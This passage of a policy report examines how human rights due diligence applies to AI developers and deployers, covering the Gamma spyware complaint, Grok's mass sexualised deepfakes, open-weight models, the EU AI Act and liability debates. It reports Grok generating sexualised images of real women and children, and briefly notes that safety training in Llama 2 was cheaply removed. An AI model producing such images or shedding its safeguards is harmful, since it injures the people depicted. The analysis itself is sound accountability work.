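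Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)* lists the paragraphs of the OECD Guidelines that Gamma failed to observe. They cover respect for human rights, due diligence, having a human rights policy, encouraging good conduct by business partners, and co-operating in remedy. The list omits the paragraphs on causing, contributing to or being directly linked to a harm, although the complaint had cited them too. The office that handled the complaint apparently could not place Gamma in any of these categories without proof of a sale. That makes the finding on remedy a little odd, because the remedy paragraph applies to companies that have identified harm they caused or contributed to.

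The UK National Contact Point recommended that Gamma use international evidence and government advice in its due diligence, join industry schemes on good practice, communicate more openly, and co-operate with official remedy processes if it found that someone had misused its products. Gamma never replied to a request for an update. The office's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concluded that the company had made "no progress (or effort)". Gamma had stopped actively trading in 2013, so there was little for the recommendations to change.

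In August 2014, after the office had drafted its final statement, Bahrain Watch reported on leaked Gamma files that appeared to show exchanges with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The office did not reconsider whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain. Two dissidents living in Britain have since sued Bahrain itself, saying it infected their laptops in September 2011. Leigh Day's *Court of Appeal rules that two Bahraini dissidents can bring FinFisher spyware* reports that the court rejected the state's claim to immunity.

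For AI developers, the most useful part of the decision is that a company can fail the due diligence standard even if nobody proves that its product harmed anyone. The most worrying part is how much secrecy helped Gamma, which avoided a finding on its involvement in the torture by refusing to disclose its customer list. An AI developer often holds far better records of who did what with its model, but a complaints body that cannot demand them would face the same difficulty. Gamma's argument about the off switch is weaker now that companies buy access to models that the developer runs on its own servers and can turn off at any moment.

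### Grok: what happened

In late December 2025, xAI launched a feature that let people edit photographs by asking Grok. Anyone on X, the social network xAI owned, could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared Grok-made pictures, including one of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated, using two AI models and some manual checks, that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had previously sued, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images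 from a slightly longer period as sexualised. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group extrapolated to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about three million were sexualised, including some 23,000 of children.

The estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on 101 images in the sample, so the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 by chance. The group also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, whether or not they had consented. Not all 23,000 images would necessarily meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, though some commentators describe them all that way. Even a much stricter count would leave a very large number. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest sites for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

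The comparison is rough because it sets videos on one site against still images, but it weakens the defence that people who want such pictures would get them elsewhere. The other tools existed in December 2025 but had not produced nearly this many images on X. When X limited image generation to some paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell significantly, although some users may have moved to Grok's private app.

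About a week later, X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such material still there.

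### Grok: what regulators have found

Canada has made the clearest official finding so far. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) covers both the company that operates X and the company that develops Grok. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne concluded in June that both had broken federal privacy law by enabling sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people without valid consent. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that he held the companies responsible because they provide the service that collects the personal information and generates the pictures.

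Dufresne recommended suspending the function on X until the companies had full privacy safeguards. The companies rejected the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports, however, that xAI agreed to some of the recommendations. Dufresne cannot order compliance or impose a fine, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada used the case to ask for both powers. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, sees the finding as a warning to AI developers that they may be held responsible for foreseeable misuse as well as for the uses they intended.

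Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided three weeks later that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in the case, so the inquiry covers the platform but not the developer. In October Ofcom narrowed the inquiry to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open, with no provisional finding.

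The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and said that those risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission has not yet decided the case. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Act mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". It also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

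If that is accurate, it is strong evidence that X failed to do due diligence, because Grok had tens of millions of monthly users by the end of the year. X apparently never assessed the risk, which is harder to excuse than assessing it and making an honest mistake.

In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of deliberately weakening Grok's safeguards to attract users and of misleading consumers about safety. The company answered that the people who made the images had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. In July xAI had sued one of its own users. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

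### Did xAI cause the harm or contribute to it?

The Tennessee plaintiffs say their abuser used another company's app, whereas on X one corporate group built the model, ran it, and published the pictures.

The OECD's wording favours treating the company's role as contribution, because it refers to companies contributing to harms that consumers cause, and here a consumer chose the victim and asked for the picture. But a company can cause a harm even if somebody else had a part in it. Grok made each image from a sentence the user typed, using the company's computers, and posted it from the company's account, often publicly where the woman concerned could see it.

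The OECD's Company V also caused a harm that began with someone else's prompt, but its users may be innocent, unlike most of Grok's. If Grok's users had defeated a good safeguard, xAI would at most have contributed to the harm. Its responsibility therefore depends largely on whether its claim of "aggressive" circumvention is true of those first nine days. That claim is hard to reconcile with 4.4 million images from an account that took requests in public, and with changes that came only after the outcry.

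The company is better seen as having caused the harm from the images Grok posted on X. For pictures that people made privately in the Grok app and then shared, contribution fits better, because the user published them. Musk's own posts might count as encouragement, but that argument is weaker because he had consented to the picture of himself. Whether the company caused the harm or contributed to it matters to a victim mostly when nobody can find the user, because a contributor can argue that it owes only its share of the remedy.

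### Open weights

A developer can also publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. After that, the developer cannot see what people do with the model, refuse a request, or take back the copies. It has chosen to be in Gamma's position, and it doesn't even have a customer list.

Further training can easily remove the safeguards that developers train into a model. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to undo most of the safety training in the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had released openly. A licence can still forbid abuse, but it is of little use against someone the developer cannot identify.

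A decision about training data lasts longer. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released image model from 2022, was trained on images drawn from a vast web collection. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that this collection included more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. The developers of version 2.0 had already filtered explicit images out of its training data, but many users complained and stayed with the older model. Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, deleted its main download page in 2024, but copies had already spread widely. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data made the knowledge much harder to put back, though a user could still supply it in a prompt.

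Open models have benefits for human rights. Outside researchers can examine them for bias, a hospital can run one without sending patients' records abroad, and a dissident can use one without any company or government being able to read what they type. These benefits should be weighed against the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models. The added harm may be small for a modest text model and large for the first open model that can turn one photograph into a realistic sexual video.

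The UNGPs do not forbid open release, but they seem to require more care beforehand, because the developer cannot correct a mistake once the weights are public. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for some months, study how people abuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights, and which version. It could also leave explicit images and pictures of children out of the training data. After taking these steps, it could fairly claim to be only linked to later abuse, or not involved at all. If it skipped them, its lack of control would be a weaker excuse, because it gave up that control itself.

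### What developers have promised

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have all published human rights policies that refer to the UNGPs. Meta adopted its policy in 2021 and has since reported on it regularly. These commitments apply to the whole company and so, in principle, to its models. But companies can narrow their commitments. In February 2025 Google dropped a list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms, and kept a more general promise to act in line with widely accepted principles of human rights.

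The companies that grew up around AI models have relied more on usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do. xAI's policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people before the events of December 2025. Such a policy is useful evidence that a developer foresaw the misuse, but it sets obligations for users and makes no commitment to the people in the photographs. Anthropic took a different approach in 2023, when it drew some of the written principles for training its Claude models from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Those principles affect how a model answers, but a company could adopt them without accepting any responsibility to assess or repair harm.

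Benchmarks show that these commitments are uncommon. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies, found in 2024 that only about a quarter of 200 leading technology companies had published principles for ethical AI. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that grades companies on what they disclose about governance, expression and privacy, gave none of 14 large platforms a passing mark in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Twitter, now X, scored highest, at 56%. Elon Musk bought the company that October and dismissed its human rights team within days.

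## What a deployer answers for, and how statutes divide the work

xAI both built Grok and ran it, which is unusual. Most organisations that use AI on people bought it from somebody else, like a hospital with a tool that ranks patients by urgency, or an employer whose payroll software came with a CV filter. These buyers are deployers, and the UNGPs give them a responsibility of their own.

In its 2025 report, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights looked only at states and companies that buy AI without building it, and mainly at systems made for one kind of task. It found that many businesses deploy AI without adequate ways to identify, prevent and account for its effects on human rights. Some buyers did not know which of their systems used AI. The evidence came from submissions, interviews and consultations, so it can't show how common the failing is. The report's executive summary,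 as quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, describes businesses as largely skipping human rights due diligence, but "many" fits the evidence better than "largely".

The Working Group uses Spain's national football league as its example of a company trying to avoid responsibility. The Spanish data protection authority fined the league for allegedly failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment before stadiums introduced biometric identification. The league contested the fine, arguing that it was not the one processing the data. That may be a good defence in data protection law, where the duty to assess falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data. It would be a poor defence under the UNGPs, because a league that asks its clubs to scan supporters has at least encouraged the scanning, even if it doesn't operate the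 scanners itself.

The Working Group also wrote that businesses "cannot outsource their responsibilities to respect human rights". It was discussing companies that use AI to screen their suppliers for abuses, but the point applies to other tools because the Working Group holds deployers responsible for how they use third-party systems. A bank that pays a consultant to test its credit model is still responsible for the loans it refuses if the test is bad.

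### What a buyer can find out

A deployer knows the setting in which it uses a model. An employer with hiring software, for example, knows who applies, what happens to the people it rejects, and whether its recruiters ever overrule the software. But it usually doesn't know what data the developer trained the model on, which tests the model failed, or what changed in the latest update. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research on EU fundamental rights, Marciniak (2026) points out that the employer remains responsible for deployment even when it can't fully inspect a proprietary system. Workers find it harder to contest a decision when different companies hold the data, documentation and expertise.

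The Working Group heard similar complaints about public buyers, who know less than their vendors and have little time to question what the vendors tell them. It recommends asking during procurement for documentation that helps explain the system, including a list of its software components. When human rights risks are high, it thinks transparency should take precedence over trade secrets. A national health service might be able to get a large developer to accept this, but a dental practice would not.

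Even the dental practice can look at results, though. As in the hiring example, an employer can find a serious problem by comparing pass rates, without seeing inside the model. This works only with enough applicants. Suppose a small firm has 50 male and 50 female applicants, and its tool passes 15 of the men (30%) and 9 of the women (18%). The rates match the earlier example, but with so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six, and the firm could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. A vendor with a hundred such customers would have 10,000 applicants, enough to make the same gap unmistakable.

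The vendor of a hiring tool is better placed to find a statistical bias, while the employer is better placed to notice that recruiters have stopped reading the CVs. New York City made the employer alone responsible for bias audits. Since 2023, employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have broken the law, but it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do.

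Workers can supply some of the missing information. In 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in Spain that gave workers a right to information about its algorithms and set up a commission to supervise changes to them. If a new version assigns impossible routes, couriers are likely to notice well before anyone at head office.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between providers and deployers. The heaviest ones concern "high-risk" systems, which include most AI used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. A "provider", roughly what this report calls the developer, is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In the hiring example, the vendor that built the CV tool would be the provider of the high-risk system, and the employer would be the deployer.

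Most of the provider's duties apply before the sale. It must assess the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and examine that data for bias. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, write instructions that explain its limits, and complete a conformity assessment, which for most of these uses means checking its own compliance. After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

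Deployers have a shorter list of duties. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, and make sure any data they feed in suits the system's purpose. If they see a risk to people's rights, they must suspend use and tell the provider. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and anyone who uses one to help make decisions about individuals must tell those individuals. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

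This division accounts for the deployer's difficulty by requiring the provider to write down what it knows about the model. The deployer then has to act on that information in a setting the provider can't see. The weak point is the provider's instructions, because a deployer that follows them has mostly done its duty even if they are bad. A provider can also shift much of the risk to the deployer by writing cautious instructions.

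The Act treats companies that make general-purpose models separately, because nobody can say in advance whether such a model is high-risk. They must document the model, give companies that build on it enough information to meet their own duties, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. Reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights counts as a systemic risk only if it is large in scale, so one app maker's abuse of one girl's photograph would not qualify.

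Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition could surprise many deployers. A recruitment agency with ten staff that uses a general chatbot to rank candidates has probably given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It would then have all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation for a system whose internal workings it has never seen.

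The chatbot's original provider would have to co-operate by handing over information and giving reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the agency with all of the provider's duties and no help in meeting them. The agency did break the terms, and a developer can't prepare documentation for every use it has forbidden. Under the UNGPs, though, the ban would be a weak excuse for the provider if thousands of recruiters were visibly ignoring it.

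In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models (until August 2027 for models already on the market) |
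| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts (originally August 2027) |

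The high-risk rules will not apply to a hiring tool already on the market in December 2027 until someone significantly changes its design. Until then, European job applicants have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

The new ban applies to systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also applies to providers who put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards against producing such images, and to deployers who use a system to make them. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore break the law even if it never intended its system to produce the images. This answers the question about Grok much more fully than the rest of the Act does.

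### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, also from 2024, was supposed to turn much of the UNGPs into binding law. After amendments in February 2026, it will apply from July 2029, and only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. The directive may cover the largest American developers, but Mistral, the best-known European one, employs far fewer than 5,000 people.

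The directive does not cover harm that customers do by using a company's product. Companies must look for human rights harm in their own operations, in their subsidiaries and along their "chain of activities". Upstream, this chain includes the design, sourcing and manufacture of what the company needs. Downstream, it includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, and leaves out business partners that use the company's services.

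A large developer would therefore have to check whether the firm that labels its images is harming the labelers' mental health, as in the OECD's skin cancer example, but not whether an app maker that licenses its model lets people create fake nude images of schoolgirls. Under the UNGPs, the developer is involved in both harms. The directive covers deployers better, since an employer's hiring is part of its own operations and its software vendor is an upstream partner.

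A victim's lawyer might argue that a developer that generates an illegal image on its own servers is causing harm through its own operations. This seems plausible for the pictures that Grok posted publicly on X. It is less convincing for a licensed model, because lawmakers deliberately excluded what customers do, and a court would be reluctant to cover it by treating it as part of the developer's own operations.

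### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination, along with the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

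US employment discrimination law binds employers and their agents. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly given its software the job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She thought it made no difference that software did this work instead of a person. But she distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants, because the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in choosing.

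In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 whom the software had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects existing employees, but not applicants, from neutral-looking rules that disadvantage older people. Two appeals courts elsewhere in the country have read the law as Workday does, so her ruling may be overturned on appeal. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions. The case has not gone to trial.

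If Mobley's theory succeeds, a vendor could owe the same damages as an employer, and an applicant would not have to sue a hundred employers separately. The theory would probably not reach the developer of the general-purpose model underlying the vendor's tool unless the developer sold the model for screening applicants. Otherwise, the developer looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet program.

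The EU's Court of Justice had already dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (2023). A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and SCHUFA said it had made no decision because the bank had. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

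### Responsibility for whoever can best prevent the harm

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and money than developers, and are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee concluded that responsibility for preventing harm "should sit with those who are best able to do so".

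The committee's inquiry lasted more than a year and drew on over 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee said in its announcement of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to stop it. It wants a new act requiring due diligence from everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI, graded by their role and the gravity of the risk. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that high-risk systems would also need prior approval, and that the committee considered the EU's AI Act a useful starting point for the due diligence duties.

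The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave an economic version of this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Passing liability down can go wrong by this standard. Suppose an image model does £10 million of harm a year through 400 apps of equal size, the victims can recover all of it, and the developer's contracts make the app makers pay. Each app maker then expects to pay £25,000 a year. Its own filter would prevent 90% of the harm, saving £22,500 a year, but would cost £50,000 a year, so none of them builds one. The developer could build one filter for all of them for £2 million a year and prevent £8 million of harm, but it would save nothing because the app makers pay for the harm.

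Contracts could get the filter built if the app makers know the risk and expect to pay for the harm. Each would gain £20,000 a year from the filter, and a fair share of the cost is only £5,000, so they could pay the developer to build it. But many won't know the risk or won't expect to pay. A new app maker with few assets can close when somebody sues it, which leaves the loss with the victims and gives it little reason to spend £5,000.

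The example assumes that the developer can filter out the harm most easily, which isn't always true. In the hiring example, the vendor could have found the problem far more easily than the developer. The committee's principle would put most of the responsibility for that harm on the vendor and the employer, so it doesn't always favour deployers, even small ones.

In other cases no single company is best placed to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer uses X-rays of adults to train a model that reads chest X-rays, and a children's hospital buys it. The developer knows whose X-rays it used, and the hospital knows who its patients are, but neither can prevent the misdiagnoses without the other. Rather than pick one of them, a lawmaker would do better to make the developer disclose the ages of the people in the training data and make the hospital check them against its own patients, as the AI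 Act does for high-risk systems.

The principle also needs a limit on whom it covers. An app's payment processor might be able to shut it down faster than the developer could, and a cloud provider could do it faster still. Ruggie objected to making companies responsible for whatever they have the power to fix, and holding these two responsible would clearly do that. The committee's proposal mostly avoids this problem because its duties fall on those who design, develop or deploy AI.

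Lawmakers should also consider what a company could have done before it chose to publish its model's weights or keep no records. Otherwise, they would reward it for that choice.

### What industry and the government say

Microsoft and Meta, two large developers, accepted part of this principle in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, seven months before it reported. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that responsibility should follow "meaningful control", and that who is responsible would depend on whether a mistake came from the model, the deployment, the platform or a malicious user. Rob Sherman of Meta declined to say what the law should be when a model gives someone harmful advice, but he expected a court to consider who was in the best position to guard against it.

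That is close to the committee's test, except that Sherman would have a court apply it after the harm, while the committee wants Parliament to write the duties down beforehand. The difference matters to victims, because a rejected applicant has to learn that AI was involved, find out which companies supplied it, and pay for a lawsuit before a court will ask who was best placed. Microsoft's word "control" is also narrower than the committee's "best able", because it might excuse a developer that has published its model's weights.

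In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on non-deliberate harm from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce concluded that English courts can resolve most disputes without new legislation and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that the taskforce expects liability to be allocated mainly by contract, with the law of negligence covering what contracts do not.

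The committee was complaining about this reliance on contracts. A contract between a developer and an employer can't take away a rejected applicant's rights, because the applicant never signed it. But English courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as wages from a job never offered, so in practice the applicant would sue the employer under the Equality Act. The contract might then prevent the employer from recovering anything from the developer. However, the Act makes agents personally liable for discrimination, so a British claimant could try Mobley's argument.

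Before the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported, the government defended the present arrangement in evidence to the committee, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that liability under existing legislation is the same whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. His department had written that organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, which may leave a gap for private deployers. Narayan replied that equality law covers private employers.

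Narayan agreed that most British regulators check compliance only after a product is released. He said the AI Security Institute makes up for this by testing models with their developers beforehand. The institute has technical ability, but developers work with it voluntarily, and it can't order them to change anything. Narayan mentioned one exception to his general approach, a separate criminal liability for developers over models that can create child sexual abuse material. The government evidently accepts that pursuing whoever deployed the model is not enough for the worst harms.

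Ministers have not yet answered the human rights committee's recommendations. In a letter of 23 September to another committee, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to act. By then, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had also listed liability and redress among ten gaps in British AI regulation, along with the lack of any power to stop a dangerous system. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles agreed before a British AI bill.

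## Leverage over business partners, and when to end the relationship

The UK committee wanted to put responsibility on whoever can best prevent a harm. Under the UNGPs, a company's leverage over another party matters later, once the company has contributed to a harm or is linked to one and has to decide what to do about the partner behind it.

### The decision path in Guiding Principle 19

Under the commentary to Guiding Principle 19, a company should use any *leverage* it has, meaning power to change a partner's harmful conduct. If it has none, it should try to gain some, for instance by offering the partner training or by acting together with the partner's other customers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people.

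The worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change if it is to stay in the relationship. A company may stay longer if the relationship is *crucial*, meaning that it provides something essential to the business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. But it has to keep trying to change the partner's conduct, be able to show that it is trying, and accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

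The UN's 2012 guide to the principles combines these factors roughly as follows.

| | The company has leverage | The company lacks leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **The relationship is crucial** | Use the leverage. If that fails, act as a company without leverage would. | Try to gain leverage. If that fails, consider leaving, or stay and show continuing efforts to reduce the abuse. |
| **The relationship is not crucial** | Use the leverage. If that fails, take steps to leave. | Look for reasonable ways to gain leverage. If none works, consider leaving. |

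The definition of "crucial" fits suppliers better than customers. A clinic whose booking system runs on one company's model may have a crucial relationship with that company. A developer can rarely call any one customer crucial, even one that brings in a lot of revenue, because customers mostly provide money.

If a developer learns that people are using a customer's photo app to make sexual images of schoolgirls, it has leverage because it can cut off the app's access to the model. The harm is severe enough to justify suspending access first and negotiating afterwards, and few people would suffer from losing a photo app. But if the customer sold hospitals a tool for ranking emergency patients, and the complaint was that the tool kept patients' records too long, cutting off access overnight could do more harm than keeping the records. The developer would do better to set a deadline for fixing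 the problem.

### Forms of leverage, and which ones survive delivery

BSR points out that the developers of the underlying models have leverage over both their suppliers and the companies that build apps. How much of that leverage lasts depends heavily on where the model runs. When a model runs on the customer's own machines, the developer loses most of its practical control but, unlike with open weights, still knows the customer and has a contract with it.

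| Form of leverage | Model on the developer's servers | Model on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | The developer can check and enforce them | They remain binding, but the developer may never learn of a breach |
| Access control (identity checks, rate limits, blocked features, suspension) | Works at any time | Mostly ends at delivery |
| Monitoring | Works, unless the developer has promised not to look | Ends, unless the customer shares its logs or admits auditors |
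| Training the model to refuse | Works | Works until the customer retrains the model |
| Updates and support | The developer can withhold them | The developer can withhold them, but the old copy keeps running |
| Contract clauses on audits, termination and future orders | Work | Work, and are most of what is left |
| Procurement demands by a buyer | Work best before signing | Work best before signing |
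| Joint action by buyers or investors | Works | Works |

The OECD suggests that a company that has already sold a product can restrict services the product needs to run, such as updates or servers. That would be a serious threat to a customer whose system depends on the seller's servers, but a weak one to a customer that holds a complete copy of a language model, because the copy won't get worse over time.

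Buyers have the opposite difficulty, because a small one usually cannot influence a large vendor. A hiring vendor can refuse a request for a discrimination test from an employer that provides 1% of its revenue. If thirty such employers ask for the same test, 30% of the vendor's revenue is at stake. The OECD encourages such cooperation but repeatedly says that it must comply with competition law, which can treat an agreement not to buy from a vendor as an illegal boycott. Agreeing on what to ask a vendor for is generally safer.

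Investors have tried to use their leverage over technology companies. From 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 that had published no principles for their use of AI. The OECD credits the campaign with helping to persuade 14 more companies to publish some, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark the investors used. Publishing principles is easier than dropping a profitable customer, so this is modest evidence that investors could get a company to do the latter.

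### Control points and the difficulty of leaving

A company with thousands of business partners cannot investigate them all. The OECD advises such companies to concentrate on *control points*, a few firms that deal with many others in the chain and that regulators and auditors already examine or soon will. It names chip makers, foundation models and very large online platforms as possible control points in AI. An app maker that confirms that its model's developer does proper due diligence gets some assurance about everything further up the chain, without tracing each dataset itself.

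The value of the assurance depends on the quality of the audit. For example, a business partner that relied on X's annual risk reports would have learned nothing about the danger from Grok.

The OECD recommends ending a relationship only as a last resort, when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. Staying is often better when a partner is improving or there is a realistic prospect that it will. The OECD acknowledges that some buyers cannot leave at all, because only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips or general-purpose models. It advises those buyers to record the problem internally, keep monitoring the partner, and reconsider when circumstances change. It says they may also benefit from explaining publicly why they stayed.

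Companies could use that advice as an excuse, since almost any company can say it depends on its software. But a company can usually end part of a relationship. An employer may be unable to replace its payroll supplier this year, but it can switch off the CV filter that came with the payroll software.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft ended part of its relationship with the Israeli military in 2025. Early that year, news organisations reported that the military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza, and some Microsoft employees protested. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. On 15 May it announced that it had found no evidence so far that the military had used its Azure cloud or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with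 Microsoft software on their own servers, or what the military did on government cloud services from other companies.

On 6 August the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. Most of the data was in the Netherlands. The reporters said the project followed a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what the unit planned to store, and that the company's standard terms prohibited storing calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August it announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

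Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff on 25 September that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's reviewers had relied on the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, because its privacy commitments barred them from opening the customer's files. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, such as the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including its cybersecurity work.

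Microsoft's terms already prohibited this use, but it enforced them only after the newspaper's report, about three years after the unit started storing the calls. Companies should listen to outsiders, as the UNGPs expect, so acting on a news report is not a failing in itself. But the September findings came from records that Microsoft had held all along. The May review had asked mainly whether the military had used the technology to target or harm people, and a question about mass surveillance might have led reviewers to the same records. Due diligence should have raised that question in 2021, when a signals intelligence agency with control over an occupied population wanted a very large amount of storage.

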